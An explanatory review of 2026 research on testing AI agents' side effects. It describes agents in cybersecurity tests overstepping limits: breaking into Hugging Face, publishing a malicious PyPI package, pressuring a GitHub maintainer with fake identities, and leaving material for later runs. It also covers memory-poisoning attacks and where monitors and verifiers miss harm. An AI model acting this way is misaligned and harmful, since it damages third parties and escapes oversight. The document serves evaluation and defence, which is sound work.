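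Repeating a closely related request, by contrast, can overstate how often a note causes harm. Xu and colleagues describe their memory results as an upper bound on what would happen in ordinary use, where most requests are unrelated to any particular note. Related requests are better for finding out what effects a note can have, and a realistic mix of requests is better for estimating how often those effects will occur.

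Unrelated work between the exposure and the test makes less difference. In a separate set of 120 cases per model, Wang and colleagues put zero, two or four ordinary sessions between the two. The number of cases in which the agent used the attacker's value fell from 42 to 39 to 36 with GPT-5, and from 30 to 27 to 24 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each model, nine cases showed the agent using the value with no sessions in between but not after four, and three cases showed the reverse.

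Testers also have to decide what to reset between sessions. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, does not reset the applications, so a record that the agent damages in one session is still damaged in the next. This resembles real use, but it makes failures harder to explain, because either the note or the damaged record could be the cause. Testers can rule out the damaged record by restoring the applications and keeping only the memory.

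The original source of the instruction needs the same treatment as the note. In Leong's tests on nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the planted document stayed in the document store throughout. The agent searched that store again during one of the ordinary sessions in 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, so the note was not the only possible cause of what followed. Even when Leong removed the tool for recalling notes in the last session, GPT-5.1 sent the email to the outside address in 74 of 99 runs, each time after finding the planted document again.

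### Judging the note, the behavior or both

Judging the note is convenient because the tester can read it at the end of the first session and doesn't have to guess what the user will ask next. Its wording can also help predict what the agent will do later. In Leong's follow-up with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent sent the email to the outside address in 11 of the 17 runs where its memory held a plain instruction to do so. It never did in the 23 runs where the memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule first, or no record of the address.

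Simple checks of the memory can raise false alarms, though. GPT-5.6-luna called the save tool in all ten of its runs but never stored the outside address, so counting memory writes would have produced ten false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 stored the address in four of ten runs, but each time as part of a security warning, so searching for the address would have produced four false alarms.

Careful reading does not reliably catch harmful notes either. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026), reviewers who did not know which notes came from an attack kept 80% of the harmful ones and 89% of the clean ones. Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how far a note overreached did not consistently predict unsafe behavior, and concluded that reading notes is not enough.

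Testers may not be able to see everything an agent has stored. To audit commercial agents, *FORGETMENOT* (2026) inspects the memory display where the product has one, asks the agent what it remembers, and then asks about individual facts. Even if a memory check finds no stored rule, the agent's later choices may still be affected. In an experiment with images, Wang and colleagues found that agents followed the attacker's preference in 6 of 114 runs where the check had found no rule. With harmless images, agents made the same choice in 6 of 240 runs, so some of the 6 cases in the first group may be due to chance.

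Testing later behavior measures the harm directly, but covers only the requests the tester thought to try. It makes sense to judge both the notes and the later behavior, then establish whether one caused the other. *MemPoison* (2026) does this with logs of what entered the memory and which notes the software later loaded, plus reruns with the suspect note removed. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for managing coding agents' memory, uses fewer resources. After a task, a model in a separate conversation reviews each loaded note and reports whether the agent violated it, whether it changed what the agent did, or whether it had no visible effect. A rerun without the note is stronger evidence than this review, provided the testers repeat it enough times to allow for chance.

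In the invented shop, the testers could keep the agent's memory after the broken-mug refund, restore the shop's database, and make several copies. One copy gets a request to refund another $18 mug, one a request to refund a $900 order, and one a question about delivery times. They run each request several times with the note and several times without it. If the shop requires approval for every refund, the effect of the note on each kind of request is

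effect = P(skips approval | note) − P(skips approval | no note)

The $18 request tests whether the agent follows the note, and the $900 request tests whether it also applies the note to a refund that is clearly not small. You can't tell whether it will do that just by reading the note.

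## What did the test incidents of 2026 show about effects in outside systems?

The testers in the invented shop can restore its database and repeat a later session as often as they like, but they can't do that with a service that belongs to someone else. In July and August 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported that agents had changed such services during tests.

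AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI were all running cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The testers had turned off some of the safeguards used in public versions of the models to measure the most the models could do. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's agents had it by mistake, and OpenAI's agents gained it even though OpenAI had designed the test to keep them offline.

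The verifier in a test like this can be very narrow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its verifier didn't check whether an agent had found the flag in the intended way. The verdict would have been the same whatever the agent had done to other companies' systems.

### An action and the reactions to it

A first-hand effect is a change the agent makes with its own tool call. An onward effect is a change another program or person makes in response, without further action by the agent. In the refund example, the refund is a first-hand effect and the entry in the accounting system is an onward effect.

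Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent's action spread to outside systems it had not chosen. The agent, running the model Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It had aimed the package at a fictional company in the test, but 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it during the hour or so that it was public.

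Anthropic followed this up in September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the vendor's live database. An unplanned onward effect thus allowed the agent to cause another first-hand effect, at a company it had not identified when it published the package.

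PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package, so it would not have appeared in snapshots of the registry taken just before publication and two hours later. Even a log of events at PyPI would not have shown what the package did on the 15 systems.

In the most serious case at AISI, the reactions came from people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, also running Mythos 5, that submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. The agent used a pull request, a pending change that takes effect only if a maintainer of the project accepts it. It also created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept.

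The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it inside an isolated environment. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison (2026), indicates that the agent briefly had access to that environment. SC Media reports that a 24-year-old outsider warned the maintainer about the malware. The pull request could have ended very differently with a busier maintainer or a less careful reader, and AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Testers can work out a webhook's effect in advance because it responds to a given event the same way each time, but they can't work out in advance how a stranger will respond to a code change.

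The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and the timeline in AISI's diagram covers 34.5 hours, while an Agent-Diff run lasts eight minutes at most. Because the incident runs were so long, many of the onward effects took place before the runs ended. But they took place at PyPI, on GitHub and inside other companies, so a harness that compared only the practice systems would have missed them.

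### Material that one run leaves for the next

A test harness can restore its own machines before each run, but not an outside system like GitHub. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for reusing the accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used these.

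Even if testers tracked changes on GitHub, the later run's diff would omit the earlier agent's account because the account existed before that run started. The account still affects what the later agent does, so testers would have to compare the outside service with its state before the whole series of runs, as well as before each run.

OpenAI found the same pattern in its own infrastructure. On July 19, agents that had no part in the original break-in came across material that earlier agents had left in a shared software store days before. They used it to regain administrator access, according to OpenAI's technical report. These agents were built on a different model from the one behind most of the incident.

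Another leftover was a software image. From July 9, an agent worked on replacing a trusted image in the same store with one of its own, and it succeeded. The effect would have been event-triggered, since any test machine that later fetched the image would have run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Material left behind by earlier runs also makes it harder to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. If some of those nine agents acted because they had found an earlier agent's material, the 21% reflects both the model's own tendency and the influence of previous runs. In that case the runs are not independent, so the usual formulas for a margin of error don't apply.

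### How long the effects went unnoticed

The table lists when each effect happened and when someone noticed it. If the affected service and the tester noticed it at different times, each has a separate row.

| Effect | Date of effect | Date noticed | Delay | Source of the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August or early September | About 6 to 8 months | Anthropic, searching transcripts it had missed before |
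| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July 24 | About 3 to 4 months | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts |
| Package on PyPI, noticed by PyPI | Not published | Not published | About an hour | PyPI's automatic security systems |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, noticed by Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16 | At most 5 days | Hugging Face's own security team |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, noticed by OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7 to 9 days | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then a comparison with Hugging Face |
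| Actions on GitHub and elsewhere | July 25–28 | July 28 | Up to 3 days | AISI's general network monitoring |

The delays range from an hour, for a service that checks everything it receives, to more than half a year, for transcripts that nobody had reason to open. The tester did not learn of the effect from its verifier in any of these cases.

Anthropic had no alert. It began its review on July 23 because OpenAI had disclosed an incident two days earlier, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, and it notified the affected organizations on July 27, according to its July report. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the delay in the second row of the table could have been much longer.

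On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The testers began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request, and ended all runs within an hour of the alert. But the activity had started on July 25. AISI says the alert came from general monitoring, and that monitoring built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

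OpenAI's case shows that an alert doesn't help much if nobody connects it to the outside effect. Agents in an OpenAI training run first wrote a file to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, on May 26. They used someone else's exposed credentials. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission, but this did not lead to a wider response. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI rebuilt the affected software store, then resumed the tests on July 7.

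Between July 11 and 13, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, without naming an owner. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

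On July 17, OpenAI did get in touch with Hugging Face, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and the link became clear only when they compared what they had. (How testers can make such links by design is the subject of a later section.)

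The alerts at OpenAI and AISI both came from systems that monitor the tester's own network, and neither system observed the outside services where the effects took place. The alerts went off because the agents also did something unusual on that network. An agent that makes the same kind of change through an ordinary, permitted connection might not set off such an alert.

### Who did not notice

Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, didn't know the agents could reach the internet. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both companies could also have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

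The affected organizations often didn't notice either. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its July report by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. In one of the three incidents, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. So testers can't treat a lack of complaints as good evidence that nothing happened outside the test. Hugging Face, which did notice, had a security team and used its own AI tools to analyze the intrusion.

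Some effects took longer to find, even after Hugging Face and OpenAI had started to investigate. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July 28 update that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI had found a few more such accounts in connection with other tests, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly.

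### Searching old transcripts

After a test ends, the transcript is often the best record the tester still has. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To collect the transcripts quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for them, but the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which included the January incident, in August while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

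Anthropic then searched more broadly. According to its September assessment, it collected about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

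Whether a scan like this finds a given incident depends on three steps:

P(found) = P(transcript is in the collection) × P(first stage flags it) × P(second stage recognizes it)

The second probability applies only to transcripts in the collection, and the third only to those the first stage has flagged. The July review failed at the first step because the collection did not include the transcript of the January incident, so Claude could not have found the incident by reading more carefully. A test has the same problem when its observation boundary leaves out a database table.

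The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a scan with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four one time in 16, if the chances are independent. Anthropic also knew about these incidents before it ran the scan, and unknown ones may look different. It rightly limits its conclusion to incidents of "similar or worse severity", which does not rule out smaller effects, such as an account that an agent opened on a public website and never used again.

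AISI had far fewer runs to check, so it could combine automated scanning with manual analysis by experts for all 122. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also announced an audit of its past tests for similar behavior it might have missed, but its August report does not include a result. METR has made a first scan of its own tests and says it has found no evidence so far that agents hacked third parties (METR, 2026).

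Outside investigators also face limits. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the behavior of OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings on about 1,200 agents that communicated across separate test environments between July 7 and 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident. That period leaves out the agents' first write to Hugging Face in May and the events of July 19. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also intends to have METR review its case, but in August the two were still working out the scope.

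OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, had been running during the July tests, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation for exactly the kinds of behavior that occurred in this one.

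### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript includes whatever the tools returned, so it can show a downstream effect that the agent sees. The Mythos 5 agent, for example, saw that scanners were installing its package, and took them for scripted actors in the exercise. But if the agent stops looking or the affected system sends nothing back, the transcript does not record what happens next.

In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Their transcripts can show when they did this and which data they copied, but not who downloaded the dataset while it was public or what those people did with it. Hugging Face might be able to tell who downloaded it from its access logs, but possibly nobody can find out how they used it.

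A company can replace the credentials an agent obtained and check its logs for misuse only once it knows about the incident. The organization whose systems an agent entered in April learned of it about three months later at the earliest. Many companies delete their logs after a fixed period, so after a long delay the evidence of further effects may be gone.

Working out what a transcript does contain also takes time. Anthropic's July report says that the Opus 4.7 agents extracted credentials and gained access to a production database. The September assessment adds that they downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A deletion is a different kind of problem from a leak, because the company may have to restore the missing records from a backup.

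The agent's own comments can mislead the person or program reading the transcript. In the package incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool output from that run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The tool outputs in the transcript therefore contained evidence of an outside effect. When Anthropic tested a newer type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, the monitor missed this incident and caught the others. It makes sense for a scan to examine the tool outputs separately from the agent's comments, and to compare both with network logs.

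### How far the incidents generalize

The conditions in these incidents were unusual. The agents had been told to break into something, and they lacked some of the safeguards of public versions. AISI stresses that it saw only a few events in a very specific setting and can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

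AISI found no real-world harm and repeated this in an October follow-up (AISI, 2026), though it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. The finding depends on how well AISI could trace the consequences of the agents' actions. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, which gives the finding more support than reading transcripts alone would.

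Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These rates are not comparable because every AISI run had open internet access by design, while Anthropic's total includes any run that might have had it, across many models and kinds of task. Anthropic's low rate mostly reflects how rarely agents had the opportunity to affect outside systems, and is weak evidence of what they do when they have it.

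Anthropic has changed its view of the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models, because the agents had been told that they had no internet access and seemed to believe it. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet.

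AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion using simulated copies of their test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The results were similar for models from other developers. Testers therefore shouldn't dismiss an outside effect as an accident just because the agent wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

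Newer models do better but still sometimes act harmfully. In Anthropic's simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

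In all three organizations' tests, agents turned to outside systems when they were stuck. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began after the agent had trouble reaching its practice target. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A tester with limited time could start with the runs that went on longest without a solution, though a benchmark that reports only successful runs would discard many of them.

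## Do the method and moment of checking change the verdict?

In the 2026 incidents, most side effects occurred in outside services that no verifier checked. But a verifier can also pass a run when the side effect is in a system it checks and is clearly visible in the saved data.

One way to find such errors is to plant them, as programmers do in mutation testing when they put a small fault into a working program and see whether its tests fail. Abrich used this method on the verifiers of the benchmarks AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, whose tasks take place in ServiceNow, a web program that companies use for requests and incident reports.

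For each task, both benchmarks supply a reference solution, a list of actions that completes the task correctly. Abrich edited these solutions by hand. Some edited solutions left out part of the requested work or got it wrong, and others did all of it but also changed something else. Before the verifier graded an edited run, a separate program checked the saved data.

### A duplicate that AppWorld did not count

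In AppWorld, the extra change was a repeat of the run's last write. Abrich tried this on 48 tasks, three versions of each of 16 templates, and AppWorld passed 39 of the edited runs. In 33 of them, the repeat added nothing to the database, as when an agent likes the same song twice, so they are not confirmed errors. The other six, all three versions of two templates, contained a real duplicate. In the dinner task, a coworker receives the same payment request twice, and in the other, the same song goes into a music queue twice.

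The tests missed both duplicates for similar reasons. The dinner tests stored each new payment request under its recipient, so two requests to the same person became one entry. The queue tests compared sets of songs, and a set contains each item only once.

Abrich repaired each template with a count assertion, which checks the number of new records. The dinner tests now required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money, and the queue had to grow by the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

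The revised tests also passed 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of these runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, and neither version of the tests detected it. A count assertion fixes only the gap it was written for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* compares the whole final database with a reference answer, which covers more, but testers then have to allow for timestamps and for tasks with several correct outcomes.

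Agents do make this mistake on their own. Among AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request. In 29 of those, the agent sent an identical request again, and in six the database ended up with two copies. All 29 runs failed, so the gap did not raise any scores there. It could matter more in training, because three published training methods use AppWorld's verdicts as rewards and train on tasks that include the dinner template. They would give a run with a duplicate request the same reward as a correct run, so training would not discourage the mistake.

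### A warning that WorkArena lost

WorkArena tries to catch extra changes. When an agent fills in a form, the verifier checks the requested fields in the saved record. For every other field, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a warning flag if the agent changes something outside the task. If the verifier finds the flag, the run scores zero.

However, the flag exists only in that page, and submitting the form loads a new page. Abrich filled in one extra field per run, such as the category of an incident report, and called the verifier once after submission. The verifier passed all 36 edited runs, and the flag was off each time. Abrich had planned 84 comparisons, but 48 gave no usable result, mostly because WorkArena assigned a new serial number to each hardware task, so the edited run and its verifier were set up for different records.

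Abrich then had the verifier check after every field, using the same 12 extra fields. The result depended on the type of field and on when the run filled it in.

| Extra field | Filled in first | Filled in last |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-down menu (4 fields) | Caught | Caught |
| Text, or a link to another record (8 fields) | Caught | Passed |

Abrich attributes this to timing. A change to a drop-down menu registers as soon as someone picks an option, but a change to a text field registers only when the cursor leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the cursor leaves it when the agent clicks "submit", and the new page erases the flag before the verifier can read it. A repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and passed all 12 correct ones.

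The software that runs WorkArena checks after each step, and a step can contain several actions. An agent that fills in the form and submits it in one step gets a single check, after submission, while an agent that takes one action per step gets one after every action. The two agents could save identical records and receive different verdicts.

An earlier check helps in WorkArena but would hurt in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, where the delayed writes appeared only after the endpoint. No single moment suits both cases, because some evidence disappears before other evidence appears. *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, instead has a model review screenshots from the whole run, because decisive cues often appear only briefly and later screens may replace them.

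### What planted errors can tell a tester

Abrich's results don't show how often these verifiers pass a bad run, because Abrich read the verifiers' code and then picked the edits by hand to target suspected weak spots. Different versions of a template also nearly always get the same verdict, so the six AppWorld duplicates are closer to two observations than six. The 36 WorkArena runs cover only 12 fields on two forms.

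Both verifiers were good at checking whether the requested work was done. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. The verifiers were much worse at catching extra changes, though the difference partly reflects where Abrich looked.

Abrich cites another mutation test, by Sun (2026), who altered the saved final states of runs in three benchmarks. The benchmarks' verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and all ten they missed were changes outside the task.

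*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) planted 17,857 errors in long tasks that span several applications, and 5,929 of them (33%) triggered no check. Some of these may have been harmless, since an error that doesn't change the result also triggers no check.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) tested a program that checks tools against written rules about what they may change. In a small practice domain, the program missed 225 of 229 faults that had a real effect. The rate means little outside this toy example, but the causes are informative. For 119 of the missed faults, no rule covered the change. For another 86, a rule existed but the test inputs never triggered the fault. The program crashed on the remaining 20.

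Planting errors requires care because the tester's own software can be wrong. In nine runs from an earlier version of the WorkArena audit, Abrich's program overwrote the serial number that the verifier expected. Abrich counted all nine as confirmed errors and later withdrew them.

### Reading a log of every write

Unlike a state diff, a log of writes also covers the time between the two snapshots. SABENCH, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, takes the agent's successful writes from such a log. Its verifier describes each write by its tool, action, target record and changed fields, and by whether it reached anyone outside the organization. It then repeats the writes on a copy of the starting data to see whether they meet the goal. Finally, it removes every write that the task allows:

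unauthorized writes = writes made ∖ (writes the task permits ∪ routine bookkeeping)

The only bookkeeping it excuses is marking an email as read after the agent has dealt with it.

Verifiers need to exclude failed calls. *AgentEval* describes a run in which a request was refused, and a verifier that counted every request as a write would have reported a change that never happened.

In one SABENCH task, a client complains by email about a technical fault, and the user asks the agent to respond. Four of the 11 models replied and also commented on a linked support ticket. The reply meets the goal, so a verifier that checks only the goal passes the run. SABENCH reports the comment as an unauthorized write. A closed-world check like Agent-Diff's would catch it too, because the comment is still there when the run ends.

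An unauthorized write occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the goal. In 7.6% of all runs, at least one such write was visible outside the organization. The rate was about twice as high when the target was linked to other records or when related records were in different tools. The last column of this table is derived from the published rates and the number of tasks of each kind.

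| Situation | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target stands alone | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Outsiders within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Target linked to other records, such as a meeting series | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Related records in different tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Linked records raised the rate only when the request was ambiguous. This suggests that agents guess more readily when several connected records could be the one the user meant. It doesn't show that linked records lead agents to do extra work when they understand the request.

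These rates also depend on what the benchmark's designers decided to permit. Three people who had not seen SABENCH's verdicts judged 106 of the writes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and it agreed with SABENCH on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on whether the user had authorized the other 28, about a quarter of the writes they judged.

As defined, the formula would also miss duplicate writes, because it treats the writes as a set, just as AppWorld's queue tests treat songs. If an agent sends the same permitted reply twice, both replies have the same description and count as one, even though the log contains both.

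The choice of evidence can change which agent looks better. A follow-up with 115 tasks added an instruction to GPT-5.4's prompt to ask before writing to outsiders or to anything the user had not named. The share of tasks in which the model met the goal fell from 96% to 79%, and the share with an unauthorized write fell from 18% to 5%. A verifier that checked only the goal would miss the second change, so the instruction would appear only to make the agent worse.

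### Letting a model inspect what is left

Checking diffs and logs requires someone to list the acceptable changes in advance. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, instead gave a language model read-only tools for examining the agent's environment and a general description of harm. The model planned what to look for, carried out the checks, and decided whether the agent had caused harm. For comparison, the same model also judged each run from its transcript alone.

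The table shows how the two judges did on 127 confirmed harms.

| Environment | Harms | Found by both | Inspection only | Transcript only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, with shell access | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop tasks | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

Inspection found 78% of the harms, the transcript 60%, and the two together 86%. These figures show what each kind of evidence can reveal. They don't measure how often agents cause side effects, because many of the harms were things the agent had been told to do, such as copying private files.

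Inspection did better when an action looked ordinary in the transcript. In one browser test, the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's, but the transcript showed only that it had saved a card. Inspection also detected harm caused by unexpected routes. Many of the file tests' fixed checks look for a particular path or filename. In 32 runs where the agent caused the same harm by another route, the fixed checks detected none and inspection detected 28. Setia and colleagues point out that a full state diff would also detect a file in an unexpected place, as long as that place was inside the diff's boundary.

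Judging from the transcript worked better when the agent had changed nothing. Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge found came from desktop tasks in which the agent went along with a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged.

Two of the harms that both judges missed show the limits of checking only once, at the end of the run. In a keylogging test, the effect had not yet occurred when the inspecting model checked. In another test, the agent had deleted documents, and the model couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A state diff would have shown the deletion because it compares the final state with a snapshot from before the run.

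The judge given both kinds of evidence investigated less than the judge that had to inspect without a transcript. On the desktop tasks, it made 7.4 calls per run to gather evidence, compared with 18.5. In one browser test, it missed a harm that inspection alone had found. Two separate verdicts are more useful, and testers can use disagreements between them to choose which runs to read.

A transcript can also mislead its reader. In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues changed only the wording around a harmful command. When the prompt described the work as fully authorized, the transcript judge caught the harm in one of six runs, down from four. With so few runs, the drop could be chance. Inspection caught the harm in all six runs under both wordings.

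Inspection can add false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the transcript judge alone raised 6, while flagging a run whenever either judge reported harm raised 15. The inspecting model also gave no verdict in 26 of 75 browser runs. Models are still poor at identifying side effects in particular. In a benchmark of judges that Abrich cites, the judge that did best on side effects identified them in only 24% of 232 runs.

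### Undone changes and reactions elsewhere

These methods differ most on changes the agent reverses and on reactions by other systems. In the table, "inspection" means looking at the environment once, after the run.

| What happened | State diff | Log of the agent's writes | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra record that is still there | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model looks there |
| A deleted record | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
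| A change the agent later undid | No | Yes | Only if it left a trace |
| A reaction in another system | Only if the snapshots cover that system | No | Only if the model can read that system |
| A reaction that comes after the check | No | No | No |

The "Yes" entries for a state diff hold only if the snapshots are complete, which isn't guaranteed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compares full copies of the database, but to get them it had to override a default that silently cut each query off at 100 rows.

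A log of the agent's writes cannot show a reaction because another program makes the change. In the refund example, the log would contain the refund but not the entry in the accounting system. SABENCH's replay doesn't help, since it repeats only the agent's own writes. A state diff or an inspection can find the entry once it exists, but if it covers only the shop's own database, it misses both the entry and anything the agent did and then undid.

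Undoing a change can do damage that a diff misses. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways of reversing agents' actions, including the creation of a database table. Deleting the new table reverses the agent's action, but it also destroys any row that someone else has added in the meantime. Snapshots taken before the agent acted and after the deletion match, so a diff shows no loss. The agent's log shows that it created a table and deleted it, but not that the table contained another person's work.

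A log kept by the database itself would include that person's row. *Claw-Eval* (2026) collects logs from the services an agent uses, along with a record of the agent's actions and snapshots taken after the run. A service's log can also show how other programs react, if they write to that service and it records their writes.

Waghmare and Sufi count a change as fully undone only if the earlier state was completely recorded, it can be restored without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition is the hardest to check. If an agent posts a public message and soon deletes it, a log shows both actions but not whether anyone read the message.

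## How long should testers watch, and can they make time pass faster?

State diffs, inspections and write logs miss side effects that happen after the check. Testers can check later, but some effects take a week to appear, and few testers can wait that long after every run. They can often find these effects sooner by looking at what the software has already scheduled, or by moving its clock forward.

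### Waiting until activity settles

The quickest approach is to wait a few seconds until activity in the system stops. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild missing features of 26 web applications. After each action in the browser, the software monitors the page and its network requests, and treats the page as settled when no tracked request is waiting for a reply and nothing on the page has changed for 400 milliseconds. It stops waiting after 10 seconds because some pages never stop updating.

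One of their examples involves a card on a task board. Immediately after the action, the new text is still in the input box and the save request has no reply. Once the page settles, the request has succeeded and the text is on the board. A 400-millisecond pause would also have outlasted the delayed writes in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, which took at most 250 milliseconds.

A harness that waits for activity to stop can detect activity only in the places it monitors. In the refund example, the agent's browser page could be still while the email waits in the mail queue. Settling also misses work that starts up again later, though it does catch work that is visibly unfinished.

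Kim and colleagues discard any recording that does not settle within 10 seconds, because they need behavior they can replay exactly. In a study of side effects, the same rule could discard the most interesting runs, since a page that never settles may be showing a loop the agent left running. The harness should keep these runs and mark them as unresolved.

### Polling, with "unknown" as a possible answer

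Polling means repeating a check until the answer is clear. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and its tools that checks whether an action took effect after an unclear reply, such as a timeout. The answer is "true" if the whole intended change is there, "false" if it is not, and "unknown" if the records are inconclusive, for example because a copy of the database is lagging. After an "unknown", the software can wait and check again, which does no harm because the checks only read data.

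Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest rate of injected faults, agents that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of customer runs and 76% of invoice runs. With the checks, the figure was 20% for both tasks. The drop is large, though there were only 25 runs per combination of conditions. Some actions were still repeated, which can happen when a check itself reads outdated records.

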